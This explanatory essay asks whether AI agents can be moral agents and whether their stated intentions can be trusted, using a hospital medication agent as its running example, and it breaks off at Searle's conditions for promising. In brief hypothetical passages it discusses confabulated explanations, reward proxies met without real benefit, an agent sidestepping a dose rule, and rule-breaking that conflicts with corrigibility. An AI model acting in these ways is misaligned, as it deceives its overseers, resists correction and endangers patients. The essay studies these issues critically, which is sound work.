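# Can AI systems be moral agents that convey an intention to act responsibly, and can humans verify it?

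## What the question asks

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a given text. Companies now build them into artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions and carry out tasks such as searching files, writing software and filling in records. These systems often produce statements about their own future conduct, such as that they will follow a rule or ask before they act. Philosophers who work on moral agency study what a being must be like to be bound by such a statement. Computer scientists study how closely a system's stated intentions match its behaviour, which is easier to measure, and how people can check. Deciding whether to rely on these statements requires something from both fields.

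Suppose a hospital runs a medication agent, an AI system that reads patients' charts, compares prescriptions with laboratory results and can enter changes in the electronic drug chart. A nurse asks how it handles doses, and it displays the reply, "I will not change a dose without a pharmacist's approval." The nurse might want to know five things about that sentence.

- Can the speaker bear an obligation at all, so that breaking the rule would be a wrong on its part and not just a malfunction?
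- Can it do what it says?
- Does the sentence reflect what guides the system's behaviour now?
- Will that still guide it later and under pressure, for instance after a software update, or when a doctor demands a quick change at three in the morning?
- How could anyone tell?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the others is yes. A time lock on a drug cabinet follows its rule every night but has no obligations. A tired junior doctor can have an obligation to call the pharmacist, fully intend to do it, and forget. The medication agent's ability to follow its rule is less simple than it looks. Halving the interval between doses doubles the daily amount, and a system that treats only the number in the dose field as "the dose" could do this without detecting that it had broken its rule. The sentence may also have come from an instruction that the hospital wrote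 into the system, or from the model's general pattern of what careful assistants write. Neither origin is enough to predict what the system will do with the next prescription.

### From text to action

A language model on its own produces only text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, appends it and repeats. Engineers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with software that converts some of this text into actions. They list the tools it may use in the model's input, such as one that reads a chart and one that edits an order, along with the format for requesting them. When the model outputs a request in that format, known as a tool call, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.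 The software can also record each tool call and its result in an action log, which the model does not write.

The same process produces the assurance to the nurse and the tool call that edits an order, at different moments and from different inputs. The assurance can influence the later call if it is still in the input, but a new session may start without it, and nothing in the basic mechanism forces the two to agree. The hospital's software can force them to agree by rejecting every dose edit that lacks a pharmacist's electronic signature. If that check has no gaps, the assurance holds whatever text the model generates, and the nurse can rely on it mainly because of the check.

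Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of why people see human qualities in AI, use the term "agentic tool" for this sort of system. An agentic tool pursues specified goals with some operational autonomy, but its objectives and limits still come from human design and use. They also point out that the grammar of a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" can mislead, because the verb presents the program as a speaker who means something. When people report that the medication agent "says" it will wait for approval, the safe reading is that it produced text to that effect. That text is its stated intention, whether or not any inner state corresponds to it.

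### Agents, patients and responsibility

Engineers use "agent" to mean a system that acts through tools. A moral agent must also be able to act for moral reasons, and be something that others can rightly hold responsible for what it does. The paper *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* treats the link between agency and accountability as a comparatively uncontroversial part of the concept. On this account, being subject to moral standards means being answerable under them. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011) uses a looser definition, in which a moral agent is anything that can in principle be the source of moral action, and a moral patient is anything that can in principle receive it. Much of the argument over machine moral agency depends on which definition people start from.

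Here, a moral patient is a being that can be wronged. A newborn is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Philosophers often discuss the same idea as moral status, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines as mattering morally for one's own sake. The entry adds that only non-utilitarian theories need the notion of *wronging* a being, as opposed to doing something wrong; utilitarians need only count the being's welfare. On a hospital ward, the moral patients who matter most are the people being treated. Whether anyone could wrong the medication agent is a separate question, and the value of its statement about doses does not depend on the answer.

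Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for an act and having to answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from two other senses of "responsibility". One is obligation, as when people say that a country has a responsibility to help its neighbour. The other is causal responsibility. Someone who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion has caused the explosion but may not deserve blame for it, and a young child can cause harm without meeting the general conditions for blame. The medication agent can clearly cause an overdose, since its tool call can change the order, but whether it could ever be to blame for one is disputed. "Acting responsibly" has the same ambiguity, since it can mean acting with due care, which an observer might be able to check from a chart, or acting as someone who accepts having to answer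 for the result.

Moral competence is the ability to pick out and weigh morally relevant considerations. A system may show it without being a moral agent. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, start from a broader definition, the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but the five abilities they assess all belong to judgment:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case;
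- weighting their importance;
- assigning moral reasons to them;
- reaching a coherent verdict;
- noticing when information is missing.

The last of these would matter a great deal for a medication agent working from an incomplete chart. But a system could do well on all five and still change a dose without approval.

Other researchers require more. A 2026 roadmap by Haas and colleagues, which Freire and colleagues discuss, uses a distinction from linguistics between performance, what someone produces on an occasion, and competence, the underlying capacity that explains it. Good performance is usually evidence of competence in people, but it is weaker evidence in a language model, which may be reproducing patterns from its training text. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. There is also no settled way to measure competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports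 that Kilov and colleagues score models against a baseline set by ethicists, and proposes looking instead for structural conditions that require no human baseline. Freire and colleagues add that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it.

The remaining term, reliance, means acting on the expectation that something will work, without crediting it with goodwill or obligations. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* presents the philosopher Annette Baier's test, which distinguishes the two by what happens on failure. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner, but a friend who promised to wake him and did not bother has let him down, perhaps betrayed him. People can rely on something without being certain of it,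 as long as they plan on it happening. A ward that schedules its pharmacists around the medication agent's rule therefore already relies on the agent, whatever the staff think about machine minds. Whether they could also trust it, in Baier's sense, is contested.

### Three levels of trust

Computer scientists tend to use "trust" more broadly. In *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, Andras, Esterle and colleagues treat a willingness to accept risk under uncertainty as the common core of trust, and they distinguish three levels.

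Inductive trust comes from past behaviour. People have used the thing, watched others use it, used something similar, or heard about it from a source they trust. If the action log shows that the medication agent obtained approval before every dose change for a year, the staff have grounds for inductive trust. This is the simplest level of trust to formalise, because it amounts to an estimate of expected outcomes. According to Andras and colleagues, it is also what most people mean when they talk about trusting a machine. A new machine has no record, but they suggest that an explanation given in advance can substitute for experience, and that an explanation can also restore trust after a surprise. For example, a driver accepts a strange route from the satellite navigation after learning that an accident has blocked the usual one. Explanations are a less secure basis for trusting a language-model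 agent, because they are generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the action.

Social trust treats the machine as a party with goals of its own. The person deciding has to work out how to achieve their own goals, given that the machine will pursue its goals. Suppose the hospital has also set the medication agent the goal of clearing overdue prescriptions quickly. Waiting for a pharmacist now works against that goal, so a year of good behaviour on quiet shifts is weaker evidence than before that the agent will wait. Andras and colleagues list things from game theory that support trust between self-interested parties, including repeated dealings, reputation, a choice of rival partners, and apology. Several of these work because a party that behaves badly stands to lose something, and it is hard to see what the medication agent would lose. Andras and colleagues seem to recognise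 this when they say that an effective apology must cost the system's *producer* money or materials.

Moral trust rests on a shared sense of rights and obligations that can override strategic concerns. Between people, it includes the belief that the other person means well, apart from anything they gain by doing as expected. A nurse with moral trust in the medication agent would expect it to wait for approval because the patient has a right to a safe dose, even when waiting means missing a target.

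Andras and colleagues describe two routes to this level. In the first, the nurse trusts the people who built and maintain the system, and her trust extends to the product. Andras and colleagues want a code of professional ethics that developers cannot opt out of. Under its basic rules, a machine must identify itself as a machine, the people legally responsible for it must be identifiable, and it must not give deliberately false or incomplete explanations in order to deceive. Developers must also archive enough code and data for others to repeat any decision later. People without the expertise to check these things can rely on auditors. The sentence about doses then becomes, in effect, an assurance from the vendor and the hospital, which can clearly bear obligations.

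The other route leads directly to the machine. Andras and colleagues propose that artificial agents could learn the norms of a mixed society of humans and machines through education and repeated interaction, somewhat as a child comes to see its community's successes and failures as its own. They call this prospect artificial social constructivism. The comparison with a child assumes much of what is in dispute, because a child who takes on the family's norms ends up caring about them, while a system could learn to conform to the same norms without caring.

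They also warn that people tend to see more in a machine than is there, overestimating the depth of their relationship with it and slipping into social or moral terms that it does not warrant, especially when its workings are opaque. (They worry about the opposite error too, since people often prefer a human forecaster even after watching an algorithm do better.) The warning predates today's chatbots, and fluent language has probably made the problem worse. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind coherent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

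The experiments they review support part of this. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings were slightly less likely to. The study does not establish that these beliefs caused the behaviour. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave let people consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems and varied whether its advice was right. Faulty advice pushed accuracy below that of people working without AI, and consulting the assistant made people more confident even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues caused this. The two studies are decent evidence that people over-rely on AI output, and weaker evidence that they do so because they see a person in it. In either case, the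 nurse cannot reliably judge how trustworthy the sentence is by how reassuring it feels.

### Two readings

People who ask whether an AI system can convey an intention to act responsibly may have either of two questions in mind.

On one reading, a machine must understand responsibility before its word is worth anything. Someone who gives their word accepts that others may hold them to it, and a system that doesn't understand this commitment has only produced a sentence in the right form. Motive-based theories of trust also support this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who reliably treats the women on his staff well, but only because he wants to keep them near him for his sexual daydreams. His conduct is predictable and appears fine, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reasons. If reasons matter this much between people, the nurse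 might reasonably want to know more than a perfect log of the system's actions can show.

On the other reading, only predictable conduct matters. Some philosophers hold what the same encyclopedia entry calls risk-assessment views, on which trusting someone means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, and any motive is enough as long as it lasts. Critics object that these views erase the difference between trust and reliance. That is a serious objection when applied to people, but a hospital buying software might accept losing the distinction. *Artificial agents and their moral nature* comes close to this reading with its idea of "mind-less morality", which allows for artificial moral agents that may lack free will, mental states or responsibility. The positions differ because a person can care only about predictable conduct and see no reason to call the system moral.

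The choice of reading changes which of the nurse's five questions come first. If understanding is required, the question about obligation must be answered first, and if the answer is no, the agent has promised nothing, however well it behaves. If only conduct matters, that question is either irrelevant or applies to the hospital and the vendor instead, and the questions about ability, persistence under pressure, and the means of checking matter most.

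The readings are closer than they look, because what goes on inside a system can be evidence about what it will do. UAB, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, quotes the *Nature* roadmap's claim that proof of moral competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This gives someone who cares only about conduct a reason to care about competence too. But the claim does not extend to moral agency, and the evidence still has to be obtained.

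The readings differ most in cases that nobody planned for. Suppose the pharmacist does not answer at three in the morning, and a patient's kidneys are failing, so a dose that was safe yesterday is building up to a toxic level. A system that follows its sentence literally would leave the dose unchanged. A person who understood the rule's purpose would also leave it unchanged, but would wake the doctor on call. Someone who takes the conduct reading can reply that the hospital should test for such cases and program the system to call the doctor, but those who take the understanding reading will doubt that the hospital can list every such case in advance.

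## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

A nurse who wakes the doctor for a patient with failing kidneys acts for a moral reason. The medication agent could page the same doctor with the same benefit to the patient, but philosophers disagree about whether the software would also be acting for a reason or only executing its program. The answer to the nurse's first question, whether the speaker can have an obligation at all, depends on this. Some proposed conditions for moral agency are so weak that a wristwatch nearly meets them, and others may be impossible for any computer to meet.

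### Four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor published a much-cited classification in 2006. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restated it with examples:

- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor mentions a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and the robotic jockeys in Qatar that reduced the demand for slave boys to ride camels.
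- An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or security considerations in its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the main example.

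A machine can be more than one kind of ethical agent. The hospital's signature check, which rejects unsigned dose edits, makes the medication agent an implicit ethical agent. The agent's replies about particular patients might also make it an explicit one.

In 2007 Moor considered explicit ethical robots futuristic, and he thought computers' lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to the whole project. That objection is weaker now, because current language models handle a wide range of everyday situations. His definition also covers systems that only act as if they had general principles, so these models are plausible candidates for explicit ethical agents. Moor proposed testing a robot's competence by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human decision makers. This test is unreliable for language models, because they easily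 produce persuasive justifications whether or not those justifications had anything to do with the decision.

*Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) places explicit ethical agents between two human cases described by the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Kant's prudent merchant treats customers fairly because it is good for business, so he conforms to duty without acting from it. Someone who acts from duty is fair because fairness is right. Unlike the merchant, an explicit ethical agent processes moral considerations as such, but it has no will and no inclinations for duty to overcome. Moor, who asked why robots couldn't be "more like angels than us", regarded this lack of temptation as an advantage.

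Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) object in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that Moor never defines a moral agent. His scheme sorts machines by ability but doesn't settle which of them, if any, could be to blame for an overdose. Moor's own practical answer is that people could hold a robot causally responsible and repair it.

### Being the source of an act

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, which Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders first published in 2004, defines an agent in a way that some machines clearly satisfy. An agent must be interactive (its state changes in response to a stimulus), autonomous (its state can also change without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether something has these properties depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. A moral agent is good if all its actions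 respect some threshold on those features, and evil if any action violates it.

For the medication agent, the features could be dose changes and pharmacists' signatures, with a threshold of zero unsigned changes. One unsigned change in ten thousand would then make the agent evil, so "evil" here means little more than having crossed the threshold.

A bigger problem is that moral agency depends on the observer in Floridi and Sanders's account. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) raises this objection. A nurse who corrects the agent during a shift sees it adapt, while an engineer who looks at the underlying model sees a fixed mathematical function, because its parameters stay the same until the next update. The same system is apparently a moral agent for the nurse but not for the engineer. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a person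 is also just chemistry at some level of description, but few people would accept that whether someone deserves blame depends on who is looking.

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, and they do not claim that machines deserve blame. In their terms, an agent is accountable for an act if it is the source of the act and the act is morally assessable. To be responsible as well, it needs the right intentional states. This use of "accountability" is unusual, because the word's ordinary meaning is closer to what they call responsibility.

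Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, rejects the separation of moral agency from responsibility. She argues that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating them as a proper target of praise and blame, so there can be no moral agents whom nobody could hold responsible. Causing harm is not enough for agency, since a hurricane causes great harm without being an agent of any kind. The separation is useful after an accident, because a hospital can identify its AI medication system as the source of an overdose and switch it off before anyone has settled who is to blame. But the hospital can do this without calling the system a moral agent. Brey (2014) proposes calling such artefacts "moral factors", which avoids implying that they are agents.

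Deborah Johnson took a similar position in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She argued that computers lack intendings to act, which arise from an agent's freedom, but that they differ from falling rocks because people design and deploy them for a purpose. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the artefact and the user all contribute, so moral evaluation should cover all three. If the medication agent halves the interval between doses, the evaluation should include the developer's overly narrow definition of "dose" and the hospital's decision to let the software edit orders.

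One reply to this view is that designers no longer determine what their systems do. Misselhorn argues that "artificial agent" is a sensible term because humans neither predict nor control what a system like AlphaGo Zero does, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. That seems right for "agent" in the engineer's sense, but it doesn't make the machine any more responsible, just as a dog's owner is still responsible for bites the owner could not predict.

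### Consciousness and feeling

The philosopher Kenneth Himma set stricter conditions in 2009, which Tolmeijer and colleagues quote. He defined an agent as something that can have intentional mental states capable of causing actions. A moral agent must also be able to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases.

Himma considers consciousness necessary, although it is not on this list. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* argues that praise and censure are rational only toward beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. This explains well why shouting at the medication agent would be pointless. Critics respond that people hold each other responsible all the time without being able to observe each other's conscious states. This objection has some force, but people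 have much better grounds for assuming consciousness in other humans, who have similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history, than in software.

Véliz goes further and makes feeling the basis of moral agency. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no conscious experience. A *moral* zombie might donate to charity or threaten people without feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz considers algorithms to be real but limited moral zombies. She asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, and answers in roughly three steps.

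First, she considers eight meanings of "autonomy" and finds that only self-governance and responsiveness to reasons matter for moral agency. Tornadoes move without human help but aren't moral agents, while people who imitate others instead of following their own convictions are. Second, she argues that responding to a moral reason involves caring about it. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is only following an instruction, because it has no desires and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Third, caring about harm requires sentience, which she defines as at least the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. Without sentience, an algorithm's "values" are just items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

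Part of this argument fits older software better than language models. Véliz writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that people can only program it. This was true of the hiring and advertising algorithms she discusses. But a nurse can now type an argument to a language model and get a different recommendation, or a refusal to continue. Véliz could still say that the argument was not a reason *for the model*, but then she could no longer use persuadability to distinguish models from moral agents, and her claim about feeling would need separate support.

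Her main evidence for that claim is that psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but lack remorse and sympathy. This is decent evidence that intelligence alone does not produce moral agency. It is weaker evidence about the role of sentience, because psychopaths feel pleasure and pain.

Companies are a harder case for Véliz's view. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, starts from the observation that people generally regard companies as moral agents, yet a company has no feelings of its own. Véliz might answer that its members have feelings and can care about harm on its behalf. The medication agent has no such members, although its vendor does.

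Véliz also makes the practical argument that if people start to blame algorithms, those who design, commission and audit them may escape blame and become reckless. This is a strong reason not to *treat* the medication agent as a moral agent, but it would hold even if the agent were one.

### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the question to language models directly. His target is the transformer, the type of neural network behind most of them. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

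1. Only an agent that can have commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Having commitments requires intrinsic intentionality, and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own (self-attributed action).
3. This kind of agency is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor self-attributed action, so they lack free will in this sense.
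5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

He supports the first premise with two cases. Someone who deliberately deceives another person expresses a commitment, though a bad one, and is open to blame. Someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure expresses no commitment and usually isn't open to blame.

The second premise uses "intentionality" in the philosopher's sense of aboutness, which covers beliefs and perceptions as well as intentions. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks that it is there, her thought is about the dog, and it means something *to her*. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, but its intentionality is derived, because it depends on people reading it that way. If the number is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but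 it cannot be said to have made a mistake. On this view, if the medication agent reports that a patient's kidneys are healthy when they are failing, it is faulty in the way a thermometer is, and only the staff who believe it are mistaken.

A person who intends to keep a promise understands it as binding, can tell later whether she kept it, and can acknowledge a failure as hers. A system with only derived intentionality might behave as if it had made a commitment, but there is no agent who has made one.

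For the fourth premise, Keshet relies partly on two older arguments. John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how symbols could get meaning of their own if the system only relates them to other symbols. Keshet thinks this applies to language models, which learn from text, and he cites studies in which models that also process images rely too heavily on text. He adds that a model has no unified perspective from which it could endorse or disown an output.

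### Why random sampling is not choice

A language model can give different answers to the same question, which may look like choosing. To see why it isn't, consider where the probabilities for the next word come from. The model computes a score *z* for each candidate and converts the scores with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over all candidates *j*. *T* is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. Suppose the medication agent has only two candidates, "wait" with a score of 2 and "change" with a score of 0. The probability of "wait" is about 88% at a temperature of 1, 73% at 2, and 98% at 0.5. The software then draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities. Other settings restrict the draw to the *k* most probable candidates, or to the smallest group whose combined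 probability reaches a threshold. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the top candidate instead of drawing one.

At a temperature of 1, about 12 runs in 100 would begin with "change". Those runs would differ from the other 88 only by a random number. Keshet concludes that sampling adds unpredictability but not authorship, which seems clearly right. If a doctor used a random number generator to pick the dose, nobody would credit the generator with a decision.

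The point supports his overall argument less than the title suggests. Keshet denies that free will depends on unpredictability, so switching to greedy decoding should not make a system any less of an agent. How the system arrived at the scores of 2 and 0 does matter. If a poor kidney result raised the score for "wait", something in the system was sensitive to a relevant fact before it sampled anything. The main question, which sampling does not affect, is whether that sensitivity could ever amount to weighing a reason.

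Keshet also denies that reasoning models deliberate when they write out intermediate steps or generate several candidate answers before settling on one. The models typically select an answer by likelihood, by agreement among the candidates, or by an external scoring procedure. He argues that they do not recognise the candidates as competing reasons or endorse one as their own conclusion.

### Testing the premises

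Negligence is a problem for the first premise. The tired junior doctor who forgets to call the pharmacist expresses no commitment by forgetting, yet people may well blame him. Keshet could say that the doctor is *capable* of commitments and failed to live up to one. With that change the premise is plausible, and the argument depends mostly on the second and fourth premises.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view conflicts with the second. On his account, people take the *intentional stance* when they predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational creature with beliefs and desires. A chess player facing a computer does better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its circuits. If this strategy works well, the computer is an intentional system, and no further fact about its inner life is needed. Keshet replies in his appendix that successful prediction shows only that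 it is useful to treat a system as if it had beliefs, and that doing so does not make those beliefs meaningful for the system.

That answers someone who infers moral agency from useful prediction, but it doesn't answer Dennett's more radical claim. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that human intentionality is also derived, because natural selection shaped human brains somewhat as designers shape artefacts. If he is right, people lack intrinsic intentionality too, so its absence doesn't distinguish machines from people. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, but Keshet's argument needs a reason to reject it.

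The thermometer creates another difficulty for Keshet. Its reading depends directly on the temperature, so if grounding in the world were enough for intrinsic meaning, the thermometer would have it. The argument therefore cannot rest on Harnad's problem alone. It depends on the idea that a state means something *for* the system. Keshet does not provide a test for that, and it is hard to think of one.

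Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. On this view, a computer with the right organisation would have mental states. Keshet replies that equivalence "at the level of input–output behavior" does not show that a system's states are meaningful for it or that it owns its outputs. But functionalists care about the organisation between input and output, which could differ in two systems that behave identically, so the reply works best against behaviourism. Nobody has shown, however, that a transformer has the organisation functionalists require.

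Compatibilists think that free will can exist even if every action has a prior cause. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential version of this view in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a mechanism that is responsive to reasons and is the person's own. A mechanism is responsive to reasons if a person acting from it would recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral ones, and would in at least some circumstances act differently because there was a good reason to. It becomes the person's own when they come to see themselves as the source of their actions and as a fair target for praise and blame.

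The first half of this is partly testable. The hospital could give the medication agent a hundred invented charts, change only the kidney results, and see whether its recommendations change as they should. It could then change only the patients' names, which should make no difference. A system that passed many such tests would be responding to relevant facts, at least as far as behaviour can show.

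Keshet accepts the compatibilist standard but denies that transformers meet it, on the grounds that statistical correlations govern their behaviour. This inference is too quick, because describing a brain as firing neurons would also leave out reasons, and that wouldn't show that people never respond to them. He also gives the example of a model that might say people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. This claim about what models can do needs evidence from current models, and people contradict themselves too.

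His argument about ownership is stronger. The medication agent can say "that overdose was my fault", but saying so is easy and doesn't show that the agent sees itself as answerable. Courtenage also questions whether design can leave room for ownership, since shaping a machine's dispositions resembles covert manipulation, and we usually excuse people who act under such manipulation. But parents also shape their children's values, so the objection probably depends on how closely the designers control the result.

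*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews several experiments that bear on Keshet's claim that the computation behind an output involves no self-reference. After researchers fine-tuned models to behave in a particular way, the models could describe that behaviour when asked. In another study, Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and checked whether its reports about itself changed. He found a limited form of introspective awareness that was highly unreliable. These results make a flat denial of self-reference hard to defend, but they are far from showing ownership.

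Fenoglio agrees that language models have no commitments, but he bases this on their social position rather than their internal workings. He argues that having a commitment means occupying a position in a social practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and stop taking your word, so no experiment on an isolated system could establish that it has commitments. He leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in such a position. A better architecture might someday matter to Keshet, while Fenoglio would look for a change in the surrounding institutions.

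### Models that learn by acting

Keshet writes that a model trains by learning to predict each next word of human text from the real words before it, without sampling or using its own outputs, and that the objective captures only statistical regularities in language. This fairly describes pretraining, the first and largest stage for most models. In that stage, the penalty for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.

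It is not a good description of how developers train agents to use tools. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, usually by sampling, and these can include tool calls. A scoring procedure assigns each attempt a reward, for example for finding the right laboratory result, and training adjusts the parameters so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, mentions one common method, proximal policy optimisation, which raises the reward while keeping the model close to a reference version. A simplified objective for this kind of training is:

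average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The number β sets how strongly training discourages drift. In this stage the model learns from its own outputs, and the reward can depend on what happened in a file or database as well as on how people write. If the model repeatedly fails to check kidney results, it could receive lower rewards until it checks them regularly.

So two of Keshet's supporting claims, that training involves no sampling and that models learn without generating anything themselves, are out of date for these systems. His conclusion could still be right, because people still choose the reward, and a system that has learned to check kidney results may do so without the patient mattering to it. Véliz's worry about proxies also applies here. She imagines a programmer who tells a machine never to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer, and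 who then has to add an exception for vaccinating children. A reward is also a proxy, and training can produce a system that earns it when the patient is no better off. Reinforcement learning makes it more plausible that a model pursues goals in a functional sense, but whether it is committed to them is as unclear as before.

### Judging by behaviour

Brophy assumes that language models have no moral agency, and proposes ten criteria for deciding whether a system that simulates it is fit for use. His running example is a self-driving public bus.

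| Criterion | What the system should do | How evaluators might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Act within the range that people find ethically defensible | Expert panels compare its answers with human judgments |
| Context sensitivity | Adjust to the social and cultural details of a case | The same panels, with varied cases |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values and resist bias | Audits of training data, stress tests |
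| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and its own limits | Ambiguous questions |
| Systemic resilience | Stay within ethical limits under attack or stress | Deliberate attempts to break it |
| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds for relying on it | Results on other criteria, plus user surveys |
| Corrigibility | Accept correction and updating | Speed and effectiveness of change after feedback |
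| Partial transparency | Provide useful insight into its decisions | Clarity and consistency of its explanations |
| Functional autonomy | Do complex tasks without constant oversight | Completion of tasks within ethical limits |
| Moral imagination | Handle new dilemmas and question bad norms | Qualitative review of new scenarios |

The advantage is that a hospital could start on most of these without waiting for philosophers to agree. Brophy admits that the measurement tools are at an early stage. He also expects the objection that this is "moral fakery", and accepts the comparison with an actor who plays a virtuous person. In his view, the actor is good enough if he reliably behaves as a virtuous person would.

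But the approach makes it hard to establish reliability in new situations. Brophy allows for "sound confabulation", an explanation that is coherent and ethically well reasoned but may not reflect what produced the decision. He defends it by pointing out that people often make up their reasons afterwards too. That is true, and it is why hospitals do not rely on a surgeon's own account when they investigate a death. If the medication agent explains that it waited because of the patient's kidneys, when it actually waited because the order was in an unfamiliar format, the explanation does not help predict what it will do with the next patient.

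Some of the criteria also conflict. Moral imagination includes challenging unjust norms, as Huckleberry Finn does in Brophy's example when he helps Jim escape from slavery, an act his society condemns. Corrigibility means accepting correction from people. An agent that considered the pharmacist rule harmful in an emergency could not fully satisfy both, and a hospital would probably want corrigibility to take priority. The choice would be less obvious with a human colleague, because people sometimes praise a nurse who breaks a bad rule for a patient's sake.

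### A definition based on causes and beliefs

The functional approach leaves responsibility out. Sander Beckers put it back in with *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. He defines responsibility for an outcome in the language of causal models, which represent how changing one variable would change others. There are two conditions. The action must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have been aware, in some form, that it might. Beckers expresses the second with probabilities. Put simply, an agent that did *a* is responsible for an outcome *o* if *a* caused *o*, and there was another available action *b* for which:

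P(*b* causes *o*) < P(*a* causes *o*)

*P* stands for the agent's own beliefs at the time. For example, the medication agent might believe that halving the interval between doses has an 8% chance of causing poisoning, and that paging the doctor has a 1% chance. If it halves the interval and poisons the patient, it meets both conditions. If it had believed the chance was 1% for both actions, it would not meet the second condition, although the hospital might still investigate why its estimates were so inaccurate.

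This definition doesn't require consciousness or feeling, so a machine could meet it. However, it is hard to decide what counts as the machine's beliefs. A conventional planning program may store explicit probabilities that an investigator can read, but a language model can write "8%" while its choice depends on something else. The definition also assumes that the system is the kind of thing that can be responsible, which Himma, Véliz and Keshet deny. Even with a weaker word in place of "responsible", the definition could still help a hospital distinguish an unlucky action from one that was reckless given the available information.

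### What depends on the answer

If the medication agent is not a moral agent, blaming it for an overdose misunderstands what it is. The hospital can repair, restrict or replace it, as Moor proposed, and direct any blame at people and organisations. If the agent apologised, it would be producing text about regret without feeling any. It would also have no duty to the nurse or the patient to wait for a pharmacist's approval.

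Predicting what a system will do depends much less on whether it is a moral agent, as the time lock on the drug cabinet illustrates. Misselhorn quotes Dennett's view that the success of the intentional stance is a practical matter, "without reference to whether the object really has beliefs". The nurse could infer little about what the agent will do at three in the morning from proof that it was conscious, because conscious beings break rules too.

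Responsiveness to reasons is the exception, because it matters both for whether an agent can be blamed and for predicting what it will do. An agent that waits because of the danger to the patient should also leave the interval between doses alone, while one that has only learned not to touch the dose field might change the interval. The nurse would want to know which kind of agent she has, even if she didn't care whether it could be blamed.

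## What a machine's promise means and how much it tells the listener

The medication agent's sentence about doses is worded like a promise. Whether it is one depends on what promising requires, which philosophers of language have worked out in some detail. How far the nurse should believe it is a separate question about evidence, and she may learn nothing new from the sentence even if the agent does exactly what it says.

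### What a promise requires

John Searle, whose argument about symbols and understanding Keshet borrows, also wrote the best-known analysis of promising. His *What is a Speech Act?* (1965) gives nine conditions for a sincere promise without defects.

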